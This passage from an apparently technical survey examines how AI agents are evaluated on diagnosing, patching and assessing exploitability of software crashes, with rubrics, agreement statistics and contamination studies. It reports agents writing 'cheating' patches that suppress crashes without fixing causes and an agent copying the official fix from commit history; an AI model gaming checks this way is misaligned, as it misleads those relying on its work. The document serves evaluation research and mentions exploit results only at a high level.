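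The agent's patches show how much of the search remained. Huang and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of files that both patches changed by the number that either changed. If the developers edited functions A and B and the agent edited B, C and D, the function overlap is one in four, or 25%. Unlike the T2L-ARVO score, this one falls when an agent adds wrong guesses. Under a budget of $5.60 per bug, the results were:

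| Model | File overlap | Function overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.7% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.2% | 53.5% |

Letting the agent test its patches did not improve the overlap. In a separate comparison with no budget limit, Gemini 3 Pro stopped 58.1% of the crashes without the test tool and 75.0% with it, but the file overlap stayed at about 64% and the function overlap at 45.7%. Rerunning the program shows whether the crash is gone but gives little help in finding its origin.

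Some crashes are hard to diagnose for reasons unrelated to distance. After ten attempts per bug, 52 of the 534 crashes were still unsolved. In many of these, the agent fixed part of the faulty component, but the input then triggered another crash there, or the fix exposed a separate, older bug. Because one input can reach several faults, the kernel can still crash after the agent correctly diagnoses the first.

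The libxml2 crash also shows that finding the right line can be easier than understanding what is wrong there. The read position goes wrong in `parserInternals.c` at line 289, moves before the start of the string in `parser.c` at line 3434, and causes the crash at line 8867 of the same file. Codex and Kumushi both found and edited line 3434, which is two calls from the function that crashed. Codex wrote a guard that works only in one parser state, while Kumushi stopped the position from ever moving before the start of the string. Both agents get the same score on every distance measure, because they differed in how well they understood the rule that the code had broken.

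There is no good evidence yet that distance predicts difficulty when code size, bug type and crash report are held constant. Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to testing this. Xi and colleagues selected the T2L-ARVO bugs for moderate difficulty, partly by how many files and directories the fix touched, which removes much of the variation in distance that a test would need. Kumushi's 178 bugs are sorted by type and code size, but some of the groups are very small. Projects above 250,000 lines contribute 52 spatial errors, 11 use-after-free or similar bugs, and one arithmetic error.

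Detecting a drop in success from 50% to 30% takes roughly 90 crashes per group by the usual standard, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. The ARVO entries that Xi and colleagues classified include 2,490 buffer overflows and 1,768 uninitialized reads, enough to compare near and distant causes at several code sizes. The 573 lifetime errors would be just enough for six groups, near and distant at three code sizes, if they divided evenly. The 147 type errors are too few for even one such comparison. Researchers would have to record the call depth, files crossed and instructions executed for each bug, then run the same agent on every bug.

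A smaller experiment could isolate the effect of the sanitizer. The same agent would diagnose each bug twice in separate runs, once from an ASan report and once from the crash of an ordinary build. Only the crash site and the evidence would differ. ExploitGym already has builds without sanitizers for 520 such tasks, so much of the material exists.

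## Scoring explanations and fixes

An agent can find the right line and still misunderstand the bug, as Codex did in libxml2. The misunderstanding would show in a written diagnosis, usually a paragraph or two. Experts can grade the diagnosis as a whole or item by item against a rubric, and a language model can do the same more cheaply. A grader can also test something that follows from the diagnosis, such as a patch or a prediction about which inputs will crash the program.

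### A rubric for the header bug

Four items cover most of what a developer needs from a diagnosis. Each earns 2 points if complete, 1 if partly right and 0 if wrong or missing.

| Item | Complete answer for the header bug |
|---|---|
| Faulty operation | Line 8 stores a 32-bit length in a 16-bit field |
| Violated condition | The buffer must be as long as the copy, so `body_len` must equal `file_len` |
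| Path to the failure | 65,552 becomes 16, line 12 allocates 16 bytes, line 13 copies 65,552 |
| Sufficient fix | The program correctly loads or rejects every body longer than 65,535 bytes |

Suppose three agents explain the crash:

- A: "`parse_header` stores the body length in a 16-bit field, so 65,552 becomes 16. `read_body` then allocates 16 bytes and copies 65,552 into them. Widen the field or reject longer bodies."
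- B: "The `memcpy` on line 13 writes past the end of a 16-byte heap buffer because nothing checks the length. Add a bounds check before the copy."
- C: "An attacker controls the length in the file header and can make it larger than the body. `read_body` trusts this length and copies too much data, which overflows the heap buffer. Reject files whose header overstates the length of the body."

| Item | A | B | C |
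|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty operation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Violated condition | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Path to the failure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient fix | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Explanation B only restates the crash site. It gets partial credit because the copy is longer than the buffer and a check there would prevent the overflow. However, `body_len` would stay wrong for any other code that uses it. Explanation C is wrong. The header in the crashing file gives the true length of the body, and the caller already makes the check that C proposes, so adding it would not prevent the crash.

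C still reads better than B because it offers an attacker, a cause and a remedy, so a grader who didn't look at the file or the caller might prefer it. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Beyond True or False*. A call to `strncpy` in a C function read out of bounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled the function vulnerable but blamed a later `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who relied on that explanation would probably have repaired the wrong line.

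Running the program is a good way to catch explanations that read well but are wrong. If A is right, only bodies above 65,535 bytes crash the program. If C is right, a file with an accurate header never crashes it, but the original crashing file already disproves this. B doesn't specify which files crash the program. A benchmark could ask each agent to predict the outcome for a set of new files, then run them. But this would test only whether an agent knows the condition that triggers the bug, not whether it knows the cause. The answer "bodies above 65,535 bytes crash the program" would earn a perfect score without mentioning the truncation.

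### Measuring a judge against people

When a model grades the text, researchers call it a judge, and they validate it by having people label a sample of the same items. Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of the explanations are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```text
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two graders answered independently, each with their own share of yes and no answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

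ExploitGym, which asks agents to turn a known bug into an exploit, has two such judges. Wang, Schiller and colleagues labelled 58 runs by hand for whether the exploit used the supplied bug, and found 30 that did and 28 that didn't. One judge, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, matched all 58 labels, so its kappa is 1. The other, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, matched 56. It wrongly accepted two exploits that used unrelated bugs:

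| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People: yes | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| People: no | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 32 | 26 | 58 |

The observed agreement is 56/58, or 0.9655. By chance, both would answer yes in 30/58 × 32/58 = 28.5% of runs and no in 28/58 × 26/58 = 21.6%, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.5018. Kappa is (0.9655 − 0.5018) / (1 − 0.5018) = 0.931.

These judges decided which bug an exploit used, so their scores are not evidence that a model can grade a written diagnosis. They also had much more information than a paragraph provides, including the full record of the run, the exploit files and the original crashing input. The sample was slightly easier than real use because the researchers dropped a 59th run that both human reviewers had marked as unsure.

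Outside the validation sample, the two judges agreed on 294 of 313 exploits, and people decided the other 19. But Anthropic's experiments, including those with the strongest model, used only the Claude judge. The strongest model retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, and the judge credited 157 of them. In the validation sample, the judge had accepted two of 28 unrelated exploits. If it accepted unrelated exploits at the same rate here, about five of the 157 successes used a different bug. That estimate is very rough because it rests on only two observed errors.

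### Judges of written diagnoses

Lu and colleagues come closest to measuring how often a judge misgrades root-cause text. They gave ten models the vulnerable and patched code for 114 real bugs, plus the surrounding code, and asked whether each version was vulnerable and why. They then had GPT-5 compare every stated cause with a reference diagnosis. They told it to ignore differences in wording and to answer "mismatch" if the explanation named the wrong variable, function, path or check, left out an essential causal step, or was too generic to tie to the code.

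Experts reviewed 200 of the judge's "match" verdicts and 200 of its "mismatch" verdicts. They overturned 1.5% of the matches (about three) and 9% of the mismatches (about 18), so most of the errors they found were correct explanations that the judge had rejected.

According to Lu and colleagues, 30.3% of the models' correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. If that share comes from the judge and its error rates also apply to these verdicts, the corrected share is 0.303 × 0.91 + 0.697 × 0.015, or 28.6%, so the judge's mistakes barely change the finding. GPT-5 also wrote the reference diagnoses, which is a larger concern, but two researchers independently worked out 100 of the causes and agreed with GPT-5 on all of them. None of the models were given a crash report, so the error rates may differ for triage.

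Judges in other security studies also tended to be too strict. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether an audit finding described a known vulnerability. It agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected the other two. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a judge that decided whether crashing inputs counted as solutions wrongly rejected 13 of 464 true successes and wrongly accepted four other inputs.

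A small average error can still hide a difference between two systems. In Al Fahim and colleagues' test on Java crashes, human readers rated the agent's explanations well above those from a single prompt, but a model applying the same criteria rated the two almost equally. The sample people read may have been unrepresentative, or the model may have missed a difference that people saw.

How well model judges agree with people also depends on the question. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared how model judges and 12 people rated 24 explanations of program failures. The two groups agreed closely on whether an explanation gave the cause and helped with the repair. They agreed less on whether it was brief enough, and the people also disagreed among themselves about that. This is a reason to score concrete items, like those in the header rubric, rather than give a general mark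 for quality.

A newly discovered bug has no reference diagnosis to compare an explanation with. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from the crash instead. The system replays each reported crash four times on fresh virtual machines. In a single call, a model then reads the agent's root-cause analysis and the crash records and decides whether they are consistent. The model must also state the defective operation and the violated invariant, which are similar to the first two items of the header rubric.

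The judge rejected all 30 reports that paired a real crash with a wrong cause, but with a sample that small, its true rate of accepting such reports could still be almost 10%. Some wrong causes are also consistent with the crash record. The ASan report on the header bug, for example, fits explanation C as well as it fits A, so a judge would need to know the file size or see the caller's length check to reject C.

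Kim and colleagues use the same analyses to find duplicates. Two reports count as one bug if a single minimal fix would stop both crashes. The judge correctly grouped 48 reproductions of ten known bugs, whereas comparing stack traces split them into 20 groups. Even a short diagnosis can therefore help with deduplication if it is correct.

### Grading a whole report

Security teams often need to know more about a bug than its cause. Google's Project Zero, which researches previously unknown vulnerabilities, publishes root-cause analyses that follow a template. *RAVEN* (Jamwal, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to read vulnerable code and fill in a similar template, with sections on the root cause, attack surface, possible exploitation and fix. The paper tests the agents on 105 programs from a US government collection of test cases with known flaws.

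Two models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each marked every report from 0 to 10 on structure, agreement with the known flaw, reasoning about the code and quality of the fix. The overall score is the average of all eight marks, so a report can gain up to 2.5 points for its structure alone. In one configuration, the three marks for content averaged 6.14, 7.10 and 6.98 and the overall score was 7.29, so the mark for structure must have averaged about 8.9. Without it, the score would fall to 6.74. Explanation C could do quite well on such a scale if its author filled in every heading. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for incident response, points out that model judges can favour longer or more structured answers, which may add to the problem.

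RAVEN's abstract presents 54.21% as an average quality score, but the results section gives it as the success rate for fixes. A fix counted as successful if both judges believed that its syntax was valid and that it addressed the root cause. Jamwal and colleagues evaluated the reports only with these judges, and they do not report running the fixes or comparing the judges with human graders. The result is therefore weak evidence that the diagnoses are correct.

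### What a patch reveals about the diagnosis

A patch can be compiled and run, unlike a written explanation. The usual test is to rerun the crashing input on the patched program, but an agent can pass it without understanding the bug. Meta's AutoPatchBench (2025) adds two checks. It contains 136 C and C++ bugs from ARVO, the collection of reproducible crashes. A simpler subset contains 113 of these bugs, each with its cause confined to one function.

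AutoPatchBench first fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes with the harness that originally found the crash. It then uses differential testing, which runs the agent's version and the developers' fixed version on the same inputs and compares their states. The comparison covers arguments, return values and local variables at a point in the callers that the two patched versions have in common. AutoPatchBench runs each input three times so that it can ignore values that change randomly.

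For the header bug, suppose the developers widened `body_len` to 32 bits. Four patches by agents would probably fare as follows:

| Agent's patch | Original input | More fuzzing | Differential testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject bodies of exactly 65,552 bytes | passes | fails if the fuzzer makes another long file | fails |
| Copy only `body_len` bytes on line 13 | passes | passes | fails |
| Reject all bodies above 65,535 bytes | passes | passes | fails |
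| Widen `body_len` to 32 bits | passes | passes | passes |

Fuzzing may miss the flaw in the first patch because the caller rejects any file whose length doesn't match its header. To get past that check, the fuzzer has to change the length and the header together. The second patch never overflows the buffer, but it silently cuts the body short. If the rest of the program stays within the part that was loaded, fuzzing for crashes won't reveal the error. Differential testing would catch it, but it would also reject the third patch, a reasonable repair that differs from the developers' choice.

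Meta tried a simple patch generator with several models on the 113-bug subset. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the generator produced a patch that compiled and stopped the crash for 61.1% of the bugs (about 69), but only 5.3% (six) had a patch that also passed the other two checks. The other models did about as well.

Security experts then reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing and judged only five correct. Differential testing accepted all five, but it also accepted seven of the 39 wrong ones, so fewer than half of the patches it accepted were correct. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 37 of the 44 patches, or 84.1%. Rejecting every patch would have matched on 39, but its kappa would be 0, compared with about 0.51 for differential testing by the formula above.

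These results are from older models and a generator that assumed the fault was in a function on the stack trace. Meta calls some of the patches "cheating" because they prevented the crash by removing or altering code, without repairing the fault. This happened more often when the model retried within the same conversation.

### How often a passing patch leaves the cause

A patch can be wrong because it breaks something else, so a count of wrong patches doesn't show how many left the root cause in place. Wang, Basque and colleagues, who developed Kumushi, measured that number directly. They tested patches by Kumushi and Codex for 178 bugs with the original input, the developers' test suite, and 12 hours of fuzzing that started from the original input. Human raters then examined the patches that passed all three tests.

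The eight raters were graduate students with experience in vulnerability research. For each bug, three of them reproduced the crash and worked out the root cause before labelling the patches. They did not know which tool had written each patch, and they used the developers' fix only as a reference. The majority decided whether each patch fixed the root cause.

| | Kumushi | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
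| Stopped the original crash and passed the test suite | 175 | 174 |
| Crashed on an input found by fuzzing | 23 | 21 |
| Passed every test but left the cause | 23 | 34 |
| Passed every test and repaired the cause | 129 | 119 |

Of the 305 patches that passed every test, 57 (18.7%) treated only a symptom. The share was 15.1% for Kumushi and 22.2% for Codex. If patches that failed during fuzzing also count as symptom fixes, the shares rise to 26.3% for Kumushi and 31.6% for Codex, out of the patches that stopped the original crash. The second pair of figures may be slight overestimates, because fuzzing can trigger a separate bug.

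Twenty of the 57 symptom fixes put a guard at the crash site, as proposed in explanation B for the header bug. Codex wrote 13 of these and Kumushi seven. Others clamped or replaced a bad value, or tolerated a corrupted state after it arose. Three, all by Codex, blocked only the kind of input that had caused the crash.

The raters agreed on 81% of the labels for Codex's patches and 86% for Kumushi's. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters, was only 0.57 and 0.62, partly because most patches were root-cause fixes, which made chance agreement high. The raters also compared the two tools' patches for each of the 144 bugs where both patches passed every test. They preferred Kumushi's for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and called 37 a tie (p = 0.0065 for the 107 with a winner).

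At the 16 minutes per patch that Wang and colleagues cite, this kind of review would take about 244 hours for three readings of 305 patches. They suggest an automatic checker could flag patches that change only functions on the crash stack. For the header bug, the checker would flag a patch that takes the buffer size from `file_len` in `read_body`, even though that patch prevents the overflow and loads the whole body. More than half of the developers' patches in ARVO change a function on the stack, so the checker could raise many false alarms.

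Another approach is to keep attacking the patch. *P2Patch* (2026) has an agent try to trigger the same vulnerability again after a patch has passed its tests, and any success becomes a new test for the next patch. Across 101 C, C++ and Java vulnerabilities, the attacking agent got past an accepted patch in 41% of runs. Each success shows that the patch is incomplete, without requiring experts to agree on the root cause. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the patch is complete, since another attempt might succeed.

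An agent can diagnose a bug correctly and still write a bad patch. In the libsndfile run, Codex worked out the rule that the file had broken but left it out of its patch, so a grader who saw only the patch would conclude that Codex had missed the cause. Conversely, an agent that accepted explanation B could add a bounds check that rejects every long file and passes every crash test, without identifying the 16-bit field.

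## Memorized bugs in the tests

An agent can also name the right line without analyzing the crash if its model was trained on the answer. The fix used as a benchmark's answer key is usually public, as are the bug report and any security advisory. If this material is in a model's training data, the benchmark is contaminated for that model.

*MiST* (2026), which describes the training of a language model for security work, warns that security benchmarks often draw on the same public material as training data. Its developers excluded from the training data vulnerability records that appear in some of their tests, and code records whose fixing commits appear in another. Matching commits removes the fix but may leave a later release of the program that contains the repaired code.

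### What a model might remember

Suppose the header bug came from a public project, whose developers fixed it years ago by widening `body_len` to 32 bits.

| What the model remembers | Where it saw it | How that helps |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Bug tracker, advisory or write-up | It recognizes the crash and recalls that a length was truncated |
| The fix | Commit and commit message | It recalls that the developers changed line 3 |
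| The fixed code | Any later release or copy of the file | It notices that `body_len` used to be wider in the version it knows |
| A similar bug | Other projects, textbooks, CWE-197 | It suspects truncation when a length passes through a narrow field |

An AI system that has memorized a bug's report, fix or fixed code can give the answer without working it out. But a test shouldn't penalize a system for remembering similar bugs, which is ordinary expertise that human analysts also rely on.

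The fixed code is probably the hardest to keep out of training data, because every later release contains it. Recall of the fix is also hard to detect in a run. An agent that remembers the wider field could remark that 16 bits look too narrow, which reads like careful analysis.

### Comparing old bugs with new ones

The usual check compares success on bugs from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this for CyberGym, where the agent has to trigger a described bug. They split the tasks by the date of disclosure:

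| Model | Solved before cutoff | Solved after cutoff | p (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that contamination had limited impact. But the newer groups are small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11 successes out of 88 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 21%. GPT-4.1's rate fell by two fifths, and reliably detecting a drop that large would take roughly 400 newer tasks, but there were 142.

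Wang, Shi and colleagues also argue that triggering a bug takes complex reasoning that isn't available in public sources. This argument is reasonable for building a crashing input but weaker for diagnosis, because the commit message often states the cause.

The check is also no longer possible for many models, because their cutoffs are later than CyberGym's newest bug, which dates from April 2025. The results above come from models that solved at most an eighth of the tasks and may not hold for models that solve most of them.

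The choice of date matters too, because a fix can be public before anyone discloses the vulnerability. A bug disclosed just after the cutoff may therefore still have its fix in the training data. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of Java vulnerabilities, splits its tests by the publication date of each vulnerability's CVE, its entry in a public catalogue. It labels entries from before a model's cutoff "risky" and the rest "clean", and reports a separate score on the clean ones. Models with different cutoffs have different clean sets, so their clean scores are not directly comparable.

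Two other 2026 studies found little effect, but neither involved crash reports. *Calibration Without Comprehension* tested vulnerability detection on 834 Linux kernel samples and found no measurable advantage from contamination. Of the samples that nominally overlapped with training datasets, 84% had no usable signal to memorize, for example because the vulnerable function was missing from the dataset. However, the best detection score was only 52.1%, about two points above chance, so memorization could have explained very little success in any case.

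*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) audits the reasoning behind models' verdicts on C and C++ code, mainly for memory bugs. Adding vulnerabilities from after the model's training date did not significantly change the rate of reasoning errors. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the flawed reasoning, although it could still help a model reach the right verdict.

### A weekly supply of new crashes

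Another solution is to keep adding bugs that are newer than the models. *Live Kernel Crash Resolution* (2026), a page from Columbia University's DAPLab, explains that fixed sets of test problems eventually leak into training data. Huang and colleagues took the 534 kernel crashes on which they tested repair agents from the lab's benchmark, Live-kBench. Every week, a program collects new bugs from the kernel fuzzer syzbot and checks that they reproduce. The benchmark then runs the agents on them.

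Huang and colleagues divided the 534 crashes by whether they were fixed before or after the end of January 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's published knowledge cutoff. Their percentages imply that 218 were fixed before the cutoff and 316 after. As before, a second model judged which patches matched the developers' fixes.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Older crashes | Newer crashes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stopped the crash, first attempt | 78.4% | 72.2% |
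| Matched the developers' fix, first attempt | 15.6% | 13.0% |
| Stopped the crash within ten attempts | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| Matched the developers' fix within ten attempts | 33.0% | 26.3% |

The paper's headline advantage of "up to 25%" on older bugs is a relative figure, corresponding to the gap of 6.8 percentage points in the last row. Huang and colleagues note that with more attempts, the relative gap shrank for stopped crashes but grew for matching patches. That would make sense if the model sometimes recalled the developers' fix, since few of the many ways to stop a crash would match their patch.

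The evidence is suggestive at best. A standard test of the two proportions gives p = 0.39 for matching patches on the first attempt and p = 0.09 within ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also matched more of the older fixes, 13.3% compared with 11.3%. But it worked on the same bugs, so if the older ones were easier, both models would do better on them.

Using recent bugs also limits what Live-kBench can measure. If the developers haven't fixed a bug yet, the benchmark can only test whether the agent's patch stops the crash. It can't score localization, because there is no fix to compare with.

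### How a gap can arise without memory

Suppose an agent has not memorized any of the bugs it is tested on. It diagnoses 60% of crashes whose reports name the faulty function and 20% of the others, regardless of their age. The reports name the function for 80 of 100 older crashes but only 40 of 100 newer ones.

| Crashes | Function named | Function not named | Total solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 older | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52 |
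| 100 newer | 24 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 36 |

Within each column, the success rate is the same for old and new crashes. The overall rate is 16 points higher for the older crashes, which could suggest memorization if only the totals were reported.

Newer bugs can also be easier to diagnose. *KernelDiag* (2026) presents a system of agents that diagnoses Linux kernel crashes using DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. The system ranked the right function first for 33.3% of 279 crashes fixed in 2023 or earlier, and for 48.0% of 50 crashes reported and fixed after March 2025.

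The newer crashes were easier in at least one respect. The faulty function's name appeared in the crash material for 76% of them, compared with 59% of the older ones. On the older crashes, KernelDiag was right 53.1% of the time when the name appeared and 5.2% when it didn't. At those rates, its expected score on the newer crashes is 0.76 × 53.1 + 0.24 × 5.2, or 41.6%. The larger share of crashes with the function named therefore accounts for more than half of the gap, and the remaining six points amount to about three crashes. These figures show no sign of memorization, but the easier bugs could hide a small effect.

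The way researchers select bugs can create such differences. A recent bug that is hard to fix may still be open, so a set of recently fixed bugs may lean toward easier ones. Live-kBench may have the opposite bias. It starts with crashes reported in April 2024, so every crash in its older group was fixed within ten months, while the newer group can include crashes that took up to 20 months. If hard bugs take longer to fix, the older group is easier. Huang and colleagues found the groups similar in kernel subsystem and patch size, but neither measures the time to fix.

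### Altering the code or withholding the crash

A tester can also try to make recall fail, for example by renaming functions and variables and reordering the code without changing what the program does. A model that relied on remembering the file should then do worse. The new names must be as informative as the old ones, because renaming `body_len` to `x7` would also hinder an agent that relied on reading the code.

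Altering the bug itself reveals more about memorization. If the tester narrows `body_len` from 16 bits to eight, the program crashes at 256 bytes instead of 65,536. An agent that still blames a 16-bit field is reciting a diagnosis from memory. The CyberGym and Live-kBench comparisons rely on dates and don't include this kind of test.

Another option is to give the model only the project's name and version and ask which function the developers changed. A correct answer would have to come from memory or a lucky guess. In a similar KernelDiag experiment, the system ranked the right function first in 7.2% of cases without the crash report, down from 33.3% with it. The system still had the kernel log and the system calls that led to the crash, so the remaining successes may have come from reasoning. The drop doesn't rule out memorization either, because the crash report may trigger the model's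 memory of the bug.

*VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if a vulnerability in a third-party component is exploitable. To check whether the answers were public, its creators read the pull requests (proposed code changes with their discussion) behind all 75 cases. Only three discussed exploitability, and none contained the benchmark's answer. They also selected 19 pull requests from before the models' cutoffs to test whether the models could complete the text from memory. Reading the pull requests behind a root-cause benchmark would probably reveal many answers, because developers often explain the cause of a bug when they propose a fix.

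### Answers left in the test environment

An agent may also find the answer during the run. The software's Git repository may contain commits from after the vulnerable version, including the fix, and an agent can read them with ordinary commands. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes this from contaminated training data, because the model doesn't need to have memorized the answer.

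*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the commit history for an issue number before it edited any code. It found a commit with the same change as the official fix and copied it almost line for line. An agent can also find the fix through a web search, so blocking access to only the commit history or only the web is not enough.

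*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured the effect on 300 general programming tasks, where the supplied repositories still contained the fixes in later commits. None of the eight models did better without those commits. Opus 4.7's success rate fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0.

*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) notes that deleting the branches that lead to a commit leaves its contents in the repository, where anyone who knows its identifier can still open it. The researchers therefore erased the leftover data and checked the result before each run. Afterwards they reviewed 386 runs and found five in which the agent had opened an older commit that changed the file to be fixed. Those commits predated the bug's fix and were part of the history supplied with the task.

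Some benchmarks provide no commit history. For FuzzingBrain-Bench, Sheng and colleagues removed it, along with the bug report and the known crashing input, and ran every shell command without network access. This is safe, but it removes information that a developer would normally have and may want when diagnosing a crash, such as when and why a line changed.

*SWE-Time* (2026) needs the commit history because one of its tasks is to find the commit that introduced a fault. It keeps the history up to a date chosen for each case and hides the developers' own finding. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley include the fix because the benchmark tests what an agent can do with a bug whose patch is already public.

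### Exploits are harder to look up than causes

Wang, Schiller and colleagues note that many ExploitGym tasks have no known working exploit. They consider this a limitation, but add that it "helps mitigate data-contamination concerns", because complete solutions are not widely available. Their judge is also supposed to reject an agent that reproduces a known public exploit. The protection is incomplete because some of the Linux tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose submissions include working exploits and detailed write-ups.

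Even a remembered exploit may not work. Lee and Brumley's 41 bugs in the V8 JavaScript engine are public and have write-ups, but their grader changes the memory layout between rounds and requires an exploit to succeed in every round. In the main experiment, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit for them. Lee and Brumley saw agents recall general techniques rather than copy known exploits, but don't claim to have ruled out memorization.

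A memorized exploit can fail when the program's data moves in memory, but a memorized diagnosis such as "`parse_header` truncates the length" remains correct. ARVO publishes the crashing input and the fixing commit together, so future models may train on the answers. Contamination could therefore raise triage scores more than exploitation scores, even for the same model and the same bug.

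## What can establish that a crash is exploitable

Researchers can check a diagnosis against the developers' fix, but a project's history rarely records whether an attacker could have exploited the bug. Manès and colleagues informally define exploitability as the likelihood that an adversary could write a practical exploit, which is hard to test. A testable definition is that a bug is exploitable if some input, or series of inputs, lets an attacker in a specified position reach a specified goal on a specified target. The target includes the program's version, build and mitigations, which are defences that make exploitation harder without removing the bug.

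### One success and any number of failures

The definition only requires that such an input exist, so a single working exploit proves that the crash is exploitable under the conditions tested. Failed attempts show only that certain people or models didn't find an exploit in the time they had, not that none exists.

A crash that one AI model fails to exploit can soon be exploited by a newer one, as happened in July 2026. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes the security company's attack on Discourse, the forum software that OpenAI uses, through a heap buffer overflow in the image library libheif. Claude Opus 4.8 built an exploit that ran code, but only with address space layout randomization (ASLR) switched off. ASLR places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses, and Discourse runs with it on. Several more sessions failed to produce an exploit that worked with ASLR on. That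 evening Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and by the next morning it had a working exploit for the default configuration.

On the afternoon before the release, the evidence would have supported the label "exploitable only without ASLR". The next day, a more capable model helped exploit the same bug with ASLR enabled. Hacktron's researchers chose the target and stress that skilled human guidance remained important, so the result doesn't show that the model would have succeeded alone.

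Showing that a bug is not exploitable requires an argument that covers every input. Such an argument exists for the header bug in the ASan build. Every oversized copy fails ASan's check, so an attacker can use the bug to crash the program but not to corrupt its memory.

Even a working exploit may fail when repeated. *Playing for K(H)eaps* (2022) points out that the changing layout of the Linux kernel's heap strongly affects whether an exploit succeeds, which makes exploitability hard to assess. If an exploit works one time in five, three independent attempts will all fail 51% of the time (0.8³). A useful label therefore includes the number of attempts as well as the outcome.

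### The conditions belong in the verdict

The header bug has a different answer for each set of conditions:

| Conditions | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| The program opens only files it wrote itself | Nothing, unless the attacker can already change those files |
| A user runs the program on their own file, with their own permissions | Nothing they couldn't already do |
| ASan build, files from strangers | A crash |
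| Ordinary build, files from strangers, ASLR off | Chosen bytes written past the buffer; only an exploit would show whether that is enough to run code |
| The same with ASLR on | The same overwrite, but without knowing the addresses of code and data |

Published findings often cover only one of these rows. SC Media's *FFmpeg vulnerability ‘PixelSmash’ could enable RCE via video file* reports that researchers at the security company JFrog used a crafted video to exploit a heap overflow in the video library FFmpeg and run code on a media server, but only with ASLR disabled. They argue that an attacker could bypass ASLR with a second bug that discloses addresses, but say nobody has demonstrated this.

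For Linux kernel bugs too, a result from one build may not hold for another. According to *SyzBridge* (2024), assessment tools rated hundreds of fuzzer-found kernel bugs as high-risk, yet only a tiny fraction became exploits against distributions such as Ubuntu and Fedora. The tools had tested only the upstream kernel, which distributions modify before shipping. Some of the bugs may not be exploitable on a distribution's kernel. For others, perhaps no one has had the time to write an exploit, so the shortage of exploits is only weak evidence that the bugs can't be exploited.

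Wang, Schiller and colleagues measured the effect of mitigations in ExploitGym by taking the tasks each model had solved with mitigations off and rerunning them with defences such as ASLR and V8's heap sandbox on.

| Model | Solved with mitigations off | Still solved with mitigations on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

The other four models in the test kept none of their successes. Mythos Preview's results would support labeling either 157 or 45 bugs as exploitable, depending on which column a dataset uses. The figure of 45 may be too low, because a failure on the second run is no stronger evidence that a bug is unexploitable than any other failure.

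### Mild crashes that proved serious

Because a sanitizer stops at the first memory error, its report describes the bug's first consequence, which may not be the worst. *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested how often Linux kernel bugs have worse effects than their reports show. It took 1,170 syzbot bugs reported with only "low-risk" effects, such as a warning or an out-of-bounds read, and searched for "high-risk" effects of the same bugs: a write to unintended memory, a call through a corrupted function pointer, or an invalid free.

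For bugs that already had a fix, SyzScope first fuzzes variants of the crashing input for up to three hours, letting the kernel keep running after an error. It then uses static analysis to look for code that could use the damaged object in a dangerous way. Finally, it uses symbolic execution, which treats the memory an attacker might control as unknown, to calculate whether any values would lead the kernel to that code. This step can take four hours per bug.

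| First report | Bugs | High-risk effect found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use-after-free or out-of-bounds read | 287 | 137 (48%) |
| Warning, failed assertion, protection fault or similar | 883 | 46 (5%) |
| Total | 1,170 | 183 (16%) |

Of the 183 bugs, 173 allowed some kind of write and 42 allowed a call through a corrupted function pointer. One had appeared on syzbot as an out-of-bounds read in the kernel's networking code. If the kernel continues past that read, it almost always crashes soon after, which makes the bug look harmless. But an attacker who controlled the neighbouring memory could make the kernel write to an address of their choice. The kernel's developers took almost four months to fix the bug, and nobody requested a CVE for it.

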